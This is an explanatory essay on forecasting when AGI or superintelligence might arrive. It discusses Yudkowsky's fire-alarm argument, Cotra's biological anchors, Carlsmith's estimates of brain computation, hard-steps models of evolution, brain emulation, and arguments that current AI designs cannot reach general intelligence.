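In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the wide range of dates for AGI will hardly shrink until AGI is very near.

In Yudkowsky's historical examples, people at the centre of their fields misjudged how close a breakthrough was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project are even less able to predict the date, since it depends on the best knowledge in the field and they have only average knowledge. How hard the work feels today is also a poor guide, because it can become much easier within a few years. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years pass before one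 graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could once barely do with neural networks, the most common answer was five.

Milestones are also hard to interpret. Some people thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue won in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had supposed. AI tends to master first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated, so a success may mean either that AI is further along or that the task was never a good test. The same uncertainty now applies to November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky expected that after each breakthrough researchers would still not know how many more they needed.

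One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up, so someone who says "20 more" every time is making no mistake. In the example above, the branch with a 2% yearly chance of a new design works the same way. Its median wait is 34 years in 2026 and, if no new design has appeared, still 34 years in 2040. In the log-uniform branch, however, each order of magnitude that passes without success rules out part of the range, so the chance that the next one is enough rises from 1 in 15 at the start to 1 in 11 after four failures.

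The cases of Wright and Fermi show that experts often call a technology distant when it is near. But as Yudkowsky himself says, experts also call technologies distant when they are distant. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of being near, and that experts call it distant in 90% of cases when it is near and in 95% of cases when it is far. Hearing them call it distant lowers the forecaster's estimate only to 19%. The essay therefore gives good reason to discount reassurance from experts, but no reason to expect AGI soon. A sceptical reader argued similarly in the comments that seeing no sign of strong AI in the published literature is still weak evidence against its existence.

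The essay also describes a useful test for confident sceptics. At a conference where most of the panel agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panellists for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One was confident that AI would not score 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were then scoring 50 to 60%. Within months a paper reported up to 70%, still below the predicted limit but probably closer to it than the panellist had expected. The test applies equally to people who are sure that AGI is close, who should be able to name things that AI will do within two years.

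The fire alarm of the title refers to a 1968 psychology experiment in which people in a room filling with smoke were much less likely to react if others were present. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because it makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that AGI will have no equivalent. Grace (2021), on the website of the research group AI Impacts, replied that alarms don't work this way even for fires. When a real fire alarm rang in a rerun of the experiment, the person sitting with calm actors stayed put. She thinks concern about a danger usually builds gradually, through evidence, discussion and a few people willing to look foolish early. *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the risks people came to take seriously without any single moment of alarm.

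Opinion since 2017 has moved much as Grace's account suggests it would. According to Forethought, "long timelines" used to mean that there was no sign of AGI coming within thirty years, but many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty. So evidence can shift forecasts well before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky's account has held up better on whether forecasts become precise, since Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range is still more than two decades wide.

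### From "uncertain" to "far away"

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long series of imaginary conversations, Yudkowsky mainly criticizes estimates based on the computing power of brains or of evolution, including Cotra's from 2020. His objection bears on any attempt to date AGI. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power, but they have no good measure of knowledge, and "we know almost nothing" about how the requirement depends on it. Available computing power rises and the requirement falls as knowledge grows, so there should eventually be enough, but nobody can say when without knowing how the requirement changes over time.

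In terms of the earlier formula, Yudkowsky complains that forecasters study E(*t*) carefully and then guess R. He adds that guesses based on the most efficient method known today will tend to be too high, because researchers are constantly looking for more efficient ones. A character representing Cotra's employer objects that an estimate can't be both worthless and predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this, but replies that he thinks the biological method provides very little information about dates and has separate reasons for thinking its dates are too late.

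Near the end of the dialogue, a character called Humbali makes a common argument. Someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each year than someone who spreads it over a century, so their distribution has lower entropy, meaning it is less spread out. Humbali concludes that anyone who admits they might be wrong should move towards higher entropy and a later median.

Yudkowsky answers with an even more spread-out forecast. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so somebody who knew nothing else might put the median another 50,000 years away. This forecast is extremely humble by Humbali's standard, but it implies roughly a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of arrival before 2050 is about 0.03%. Humbali must admit that this sounds overconfident.

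A distribution spread over many years can still imply a confident answer to a particular question. The least committed answer to whether superintelligence will arrive before 2050 is 50%, and moving probability into distant centuries eventually takes a forecaster further from it. Maximising entropy also gives no stopping point, because a distribution over an endless future can always be stretched further.

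A forecaster can have sound reasons for moving a date later. Yudkowsky pushes his own dates back a little because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects. He is correcting an error whose direction he knows, unlike someone who adds years because they might be wrong in some unspecified way. Uncertainty also raises the average wait more readily than the median, since one scenario with a delay of five centuries adds more to the average than many with a delay of five years. Someone who reports an average will therefore give a later date than someone with the same beliefs who reports a median.

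The blogger Scott Alexander describes a cruder version of Humbali's error in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the argument that nobody can predict how AI will go, so it will be fine. The equivalent argument about dates is that nobody knows when superintelligence will come, so it is a long way off. Alexander considers three ways to repair the argument about risk, and each has a counterpart for dates.

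Using base rates instead, on the grounds that events this large are rare, gives an answer that depends on which past years one counts. Under a simple rule due to Laplace, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* years without success is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting the 70 years since AI became a field in 1956 gives a 24% chance of success in the 23 years before 2050. Counting only the 14 years since deep neural networks became dominant in 2012 gives 61%.

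Another repair fails because it relies on counting scenarios. Superintelligence before 2050 is only one of many possible futures, but that doesn't make it improbable, because the number of futures depends on how finely one divides them, and there is no reason to treat them as equally likely. The last repair, which puts the burden of proof on whoever says "soon", fails because a lack of proof that superintelligence will arrive soon is not evidence that it will arrive late. Alexander's counterexample is the early response to the coronavirus, when doctors took the lack of studies showing that it spread between people as a reason to relax.

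His own rule of assigning 50% under total uncertainty doesn't work for dates either. A forecaster who gave 50% to arrival before 2040 and 50% to arrival before 2060 would be claiming that it can't happen in the twenty years between. To be consistent, a forecaster has to spread probability over calendar years or an underlying quantity such as R, and then defend that choice.

This uncertainty doesn't justify concluding that superintelligence will arrive soon. In his essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts find that outcome credible too.

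### What trends can measure without a map

A forecaster who relies on trends has a good answer to much of this. AI companies are working outwards from designs they already have, rather than drawing minds at random from the whole space, and they can measure how much these designs improve with more computation, data and research. Similarly, an oil company can predict the output of a field it is already drilling without a map of the entire Earth's crust.

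One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay defended the focus on computing power. The commenter argued that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few, so forecasters should give most attention to the input that has changed most. The commenter added that forecasts from inputs had done relatively well by the modest standards of technology forecasting.

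The next five years mostly supported this reply. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that progress has followed measurable trends and that the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky expected has not occurred. Yudkowsky had also suspected that the exact design of the GPT models, scaled up, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Later models went much further, but developers also changed how they trained them, so this is not an exact test of his suspicion.

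Cotra's dates were nevertheless about twenty years too late by the standards of current forecasts. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier account of the dispute, her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. The main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She and a later forecaster who built on her work expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected figures, the later forecaster's model gives 2030. A mistake about E(*t*), the half of the problem that people can measure, moved the estimate by more than a decade.

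Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for his conclusion, but not for his account of how it would come about. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find something better first. Both possibilities lead to dates before 2050, so he didn't need to know which would happen. So far the first seems to be happening.

Trends in ability are even closer to what a forecaster wants than trends in computation. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, discusses the best-known one, from the evaluation organisation METR. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

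When growth is this fast, even a large error about the horizon AI needs to take over AI research shifts the forecast date only slightly, as long as the trend holds and the required horizon lies somewhere along it. For example, horizons of one month and one year differ by a factor of 12, which is about three and a half doublings, or 14 months at the recent pace.

That last condition is the one we can't check from a trend. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems with clear feedback, and a system could score very high on them while lacking something that other intellectual work requires. Wiblin points out that coding is a shrinking part of what staff at AI companies do, and that progress on messy tasks could lag behind coding by many years. An average can also hide large differences among METR's own tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, a model that succeeds half the time overall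 always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third.

Trends can also change, as the time horizon's did in 2024, when models learned to reason at length before answering and it began to grow faster. Nobody could have predicted that from the earlier curve. Alexander considers this change too small to count as a new paradigm. If the space of minds has the gaps that Sloman described, there could be larger speedups or slowdowns that nobody could predict from a smooth curve.

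In the invented example, evidence from trends would support one order of magnitude a year. It would not show whether the range for R should be 5 orders or 15, or whether the chance that no scale is enough should be 30% or 3%, and these choices moved the probability for 2030 from 19% to 80%. Some of this uncertainty will shrink with time. If 2030 ends without superintelligence, the forecaster with the five-order range must expect it by early 2034, while the one with the fifteen-order range would lower the chance of arrival before 2050 from 65% to 52%. Narrowing the range sooner requires an example of general intelligence whose computing needs people can estimate, and forecasters have usually used the human brain.

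## What brains and evolution say about how hard a general mind is to build

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over its first twenty years it uses around 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as a European household uses in one year. Evolution produced it without a plan, by keeping variations that helped animals reproduce. So at least one design for a general mind exists, an unplanned search can find it, and it runs on little power.

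The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers will probably build human-level AI before long. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible well before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument also assumes that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard for evolution to find, and that whatever evolution can find without extraordinary luck isn't extremely hard for engineers to build. The existence of humans shows that a general mind is possible, which few people in the debate deny, but it doesn't establish either assumption.

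### How much computing a brain does

The brain is more useful for estimating how much computing power a general mind needs to run. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. He was working for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

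His main method counts the signals between neurons. A neuron sends out electrical pulses called spikes, which affect other neurons at junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second

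He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each arrival, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Working out when each neuron should fire takes about the same amount of computation, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each of 10^11 neurons. He thinks learning probably fits within this range too, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

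Carlsmith checked the range by comparing parts of the brain with software that does a similar job. An efficient image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 per second at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. If that work uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and fully matching humans would take a hundred times more computation, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. He calls these inputs "very made-up". Networks that imitate the retina give a higher estimate, between 10^16 and 10^20.

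Physics provides a looser check. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. The brain may not compute in a way that resembles FLOP, so this isn't a strict ceiling.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he sees an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures than neuroscientists in general do.

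In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10^17. Hardware fast enough to run a human-level mind therefore probably existed by then, but running one would also have required enough memory and software that nobody had. The speed required could be lower still. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in the only bridge you know of. That many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

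### Cotra's biological anchors

A running cost doesn't give a date, because developers also have to find the software, and in machine learning they do that by training. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. She meant a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists them in its guide to the report:

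| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It costs what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
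| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | It costs what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | It costs much more than the anchors imply | – | 10% |

Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP in that time. By 2022, Google had trained PaLM with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it was still far from a general mind. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher than the brain's 10^24 FLOP, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature and because a very low figure would have implied that models that already existed should have been close to transformative. The lifetime anchor also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with.

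The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, roughly 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 were alive at any time. Over a billion years that comes to around 10^41 FLOP. A later piece in Planned Obsolescence used estimates of energy consumption to put the upper limit slightly lower, at 2 × 10^40. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate, starting from the world's insects, and found that rerunning evolution within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second. A century of further progress in chips at the usual pace would not have provided enough computing power. But much of natural selection was for traits such as resistance to parasites, which an engineer could skip, and they thought this might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or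 even 25 orders of magnitude.

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the three neural network anchors. For all three, she assumed that the model does about as much computation as a brain for each second of data, and she used how existing networks scale to estimate how much data it needs. The anchors differ in their "horizon", which is how much data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question, the horizon is about the time it takes to read the question, while for running a company it might be years. Moving from the short horizon to the long one multiplies the computation needed for training by about 100,000, and Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report.

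The anchors' combined weight, counted from the lowest compute estimate up, passes 50% at the medium horizon, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. GPT-3, the leading model of the time, had used about 10^23, so the gap was around eleven and a half orders of magnitude. Cotra expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets to close it, though she capped spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her model gave about a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. She thought it overestimated the chance of arrival by early dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the chance by later dates, because researchers would have time to find other routes.

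By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and her early 2026 forecast for a self-sufficient AI population implies a median before 2036. At roughly the yearly growth she had assumed, effective compute would take 21 years to grow by eleven and a half orders of magnitude, even if growth never slowed. At the actual rate it would take 11 years, until 2031.

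The anchors themselves are harder to check. Cotra's horizon measures how soon feedback comes during training. Alexander compares it with the length of the tasks that a trained model completes, and argues that the shortest horizon is now ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, yet is not transformative. But pretraining gives feedback on every token, and models that began with it now finish jobs lasting hours. That suggests long tasks may not need feedback that takes equally long to arrive, which favours the anchors that require less compute. Alexander also finds that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result.

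Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because nothing forces engineers to use computation the way biology does. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the criticisms of the report but defends a more modest use of it, which is to set limits on the date. This is the better reading, because an engineer with gradient descent should need less computation than blind mutation did. There is no reason to expect training to take exactly as much as a childhood or a billion years of evolution.

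### What fits in a genome

The size of the human genome also limits how complicated the design of a learning brain can be. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has 10^14 or more synapses, and describing them with even one bit each would take more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome holds. The genome must therefore encode rules for growing a brain and for letting experience adjust it, rather than a list of connections.

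The part of the genome that specifies the brain must be smaller than 750 megabytes, because the same genome also builds the liver and the immune system, and much of it has no known function. So if Boris is right that current AI lacks an ingredient, it is probably compact. It could be a learning rule or a way of organising memory, but it can't be a vast catalogue of hand-entered facts about the world.

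But the 750 megabytes in the genome don't describe everything needed to build a brain. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads DNA, and chemistry folds the resulting proteins without the genome having to encode how. A program might have to spell out some of these processes. The figure also leaves out everything a person learns after birth, including the language and science that earlier generations worked out. And a short description can take a huge amount of computation to run, as AIXI shows, or to find, since there are 2^6,000,000,000 possible strings of 750 megabytes.

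Cotra's genome anchor estimates how much computation the search would take. It assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, less than a hundredth of the number in GPT-3. The model uses as much computing power as a brain and gets useful feedback only after years of experience. This resembles the way evolution tests a genome by letting an animal live, except that gradient descent would choose the changes. Cotra raised the estimate because the successful networks of the time looked nothing like genomes.

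### Whether evolution was lucky

The evolution anchor can serve as an upper limit only if evolution on Earth didn't depend on extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth series of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In either case, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. In the second case, repeating evolution with a reasonable chance of success would require simulating about 10^1000 planets, which would raise the computation required from 10^41 FLOP to 10^1041.

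This is an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the dispute with a coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times likelier than tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for whichever possibility contains more people. That favours tails a hundred to one before you see your room number, which cancels the evidence from the room and leaves the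 probability of heads at 50%.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more planets would then have observers like us. Someone who began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely would end up considering easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely, which is enough to outweigh other evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling a question about biology almost without looking at any biology. With self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence either way, because every evolved civilisation finds that it evolved. The evidence then has to come from details that would not be guaranteed if we had evolved by luck, such as the timing of evolution and the intelligence of other animals.

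### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of some 10 billion years. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have found ourselves on a younger planet. He also thought it would be a strange coincidence if the expected time for intelligence to evolve were close to the Sun's lifetime, since the biology has nothing to do with the physics of stars. He concluded that the expected time is far longer than the Sun's life and that Earth is a rare success. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) criticise this conclusion in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

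Carter explained the rarity by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. If *n* such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Among the few planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*,

share that have finished by time *t* = (*t* / *T*)^*n*

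average finishing time = *nT* / (*n* + 1)

With one step, successful planets finish, on average, halfway through their habitable period, which fitted Carter's figures. Later climate models gave Earth only about another billion habitable years, so humans appeared about four fifths of the way through, which fits four steps best. Larger numbers fit less well, since with seven steps only 21% (0.8^7) of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth.

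The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking five locks within an hour. Anyone who succeeds must have been lucky with all the hard locks, so a lock that should have taken a million years will have taken about as long as one that should have taken ten hours. The timing of evolution's hard steps can therefore limit how many there were, but it doesn't show how hard each one was. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 840 million years apart on average, and are spaced as evenly as the model predicts.

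Mills and colleagues offer an explanation without any hard steps. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. However easily humans might have evolved, they could not have survived during the first 91% of Earth's history. A step that seems to have happened only once need not have been hard either. Other lineages may have taken it too and died out without trace, or the first to take it may have prevented others from doing so. An amoeba, *Paulinella*, turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis around 100 million years ago, something biologists had long thought complex cells had done only once. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would not know about this second case.

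Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified Carter's model, and its defenders have since adapted it. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) includes the total time, Δ, spent waiting after steps for the planet to change enough to make the next one possible. The average finishing time becomes (*nT* + Δ) / (*n* + 1). With *T* at 5.7 billion years and Δ at 1.5 billion, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson's candidates for these steps are photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. He suggests that telescopes could test the two accounts, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common around other stars if there are no hard steps and extremely rare if photosynthesis was one.

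Most of this dispute doesn't matter for AI. Nobody has to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell to build a thinking machine, so AI could be easy to build even if intelligent life is very rare in the galaxy. Only a hard step in the evolution of brains would be a problem for engineers. Watson still counts the emergence of humans as one, partly because he sees no reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. But Shulman and Bostrom infer from the timing model that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

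### Crows and octopuses

Humans would find intelligence in their own ancestry however unlikely it was to evolve, so intelligence in other lineages is better evidence of how hard it is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

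If complex learning and tool use had been extremely unlikely to evolve, we would expect to find them only among our ancestors and close relatives. Slides by Shulman, published by the research institute MIRI, list the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or an earlier stroke of luck may have produced a worm whose nervous system was easy to extend.

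These species all inherited their neurons from the same worm, so it is hard to rule out, from animals alone, that those neurons had some very unlikely feature that intelligence needs. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Progress in AI since 2012 has made this worry less serious. Artificial networks do a great deal with units much simpler than neurons, so much of intelligence doesn't depend on any such feature.

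The gap between crows and humans is the larger problem for the argument. No other living species has human-level intelligence, and the intelligence of crows and octopuses may not scale up to it, just as a chess program doesn't become a general mind by getting better at chess. Mills and colleagues reply that nearly every ability behind human technology exists to a lesser degree in some other animal, and that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by driving their rivals to extinction. If the first technological species usually does that, it will be alone even where intelligence evolves easily, so the absence of a second one on Earth is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve.

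Language models also outperform crows at many things, including mathematics, but they learned from human writing. With that help, engineers can close much of the gap between crows and humans. We still don't know whether evolution needed luck to close it the first time.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, then running a model of it on a computer. Because this copies a design known to work, no one would have to find one, and the arguments about rare designs and hard steps do not apply.

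The computing power required depends on how much detail the copy needs. Carlsmith's range covers any software that can do the brain's tasks, but an emulation has to do them the way the brain does. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, an electrically realistic model of one neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second, or about 10^17 for a whole brain. Modelling the branches of each neuron separately would raise the whole-brain figure to between 10^20 and 10^21.

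Scanning is much further behind. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a nematode worm in 1986. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system followed in 2025. The same year, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is more than a million times larger.

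A wiring diagram also lacks much of what an emulation needs, such as the strength of each synapse, the effects of chemicals that spread between cells, and the rules for how connections change. Researchers had the worm's diagram for decades but could not reproduce all of the worm's behaviour. They have had more success with the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a very simple model of its wiring and correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and help to start feeding, though this is still far from emulating a fly that learns.

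A working brain emulation would start with the abilities of the person whose brain it copied. Running it a thousand times faster would let it do more work in the same time, but making it superintelligent would require finding changes that improve the mind itself, and nobody knows how hard that is.

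## Arguments that current AI designs cannot reach general intelligence

AI companies train large neural networks by gradient descent, rather than copying brains or rerunning evolution. Several well-known researchers think this approach will never produce general intelligence. If they are right, today's progress will stop short of superintelligence however much the companies spend, and the date depends on when somebody finds a different design.

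### A theorem about human-like AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use a mathematical proof to argue that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast as the situations it must handle become more complex. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

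They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, described in at most *n* bits, with something a human might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

P(A(*s*) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(*n*)

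The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing works 1% of the time and Ingenia only has to do slightly better. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that exists or ever will, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. She only needs a non-negligible chance of finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

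The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. You receive strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could run it several times on the labelled strings and test the resulting programs on new labelled strings. If one beat chance, you would conclude that the labels were predictable, and if none did, that they weren't. This would be a fast solution to an intractable problem, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

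*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any labelled strings from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, where it might fail even if it works on human behaviour. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

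The proof does not depend on the data coming from humans. Guerzhoy points out that if the situations and behaviours were replaced with photographs and their labels, it would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Real data have structure that a learner can exploit. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and nearby points in a photograph tend to belong to the same object. A learning method that favours the kinds of pattern found in its data has a good inductive bias, and it can succeed where a blind search would fail. Children also learn human-like behaviour from examples, starting with biases from their genes.

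Defenders of the theorem could reply that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include patterns too hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the written working, the patterns may become much easier to learn. If the data leave it out, the learner faces tasks like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, and failing at those is weak evidence about intelligence. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have done so.

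Even if the theorem were repaired, it would have little bearing on superintelligence, because it concerns resemblance to humans. A chess engine beats every human while playing moves that few humans would choose. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI would seem human-like in casual tests but fail careful ones. That prediction still describes models that do well at research mathematics but misjudge their own ideas. The models have taken over more intellectual work despite these oddities.

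### World models, reliability and learning on the job

Other critics accept that machines can learn to be intelligent but think language models are the wrong design. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and later left Meta to start a company based on a different approach. He thinks language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what an action will do. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that compresses what it observes into a short description and predicts the next description rather than every detail. For example, it might predict that a car will turn left but ignore how the leaves behind it will move. A planner then compares the predicted results of different actions and picks the best one.

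LeCun has also argued that models which write one token after another are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are permanent, and reasoning models fix many of theirs. If a model catches 99% of its errors, the effective *e* falls to 0.001% and the chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an uncorrected error rises to 90%. Models now complete tasks far longer than that, so this version of LeCun's argument has failed. His point about world models is harder to settle. Models can work out the rules of simple games they have never seen, but a game on a small grid is much easier to predict than a real setting such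 as a kitchen.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks are good at rough pattern recognition but unreliable when a case differs from those they trained on, and that AI needs to combine them with symbols and explicit rules. Progress since then makes the title look badly wrong. However, developers have given their models programming tools and proof checkers, and Marcus has argued that this vindicates his view.

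He has a point, because a checker can make an unreliable model very useful. A model with a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and the checker will pick it out. Five hundred attempts at a business plan don't help in the same way if nobody can tell which is best. Marcus's criticism therefore still applies to work that can't be reliably checked, where Anthropic found pervasive failures of judgement in its own best model.

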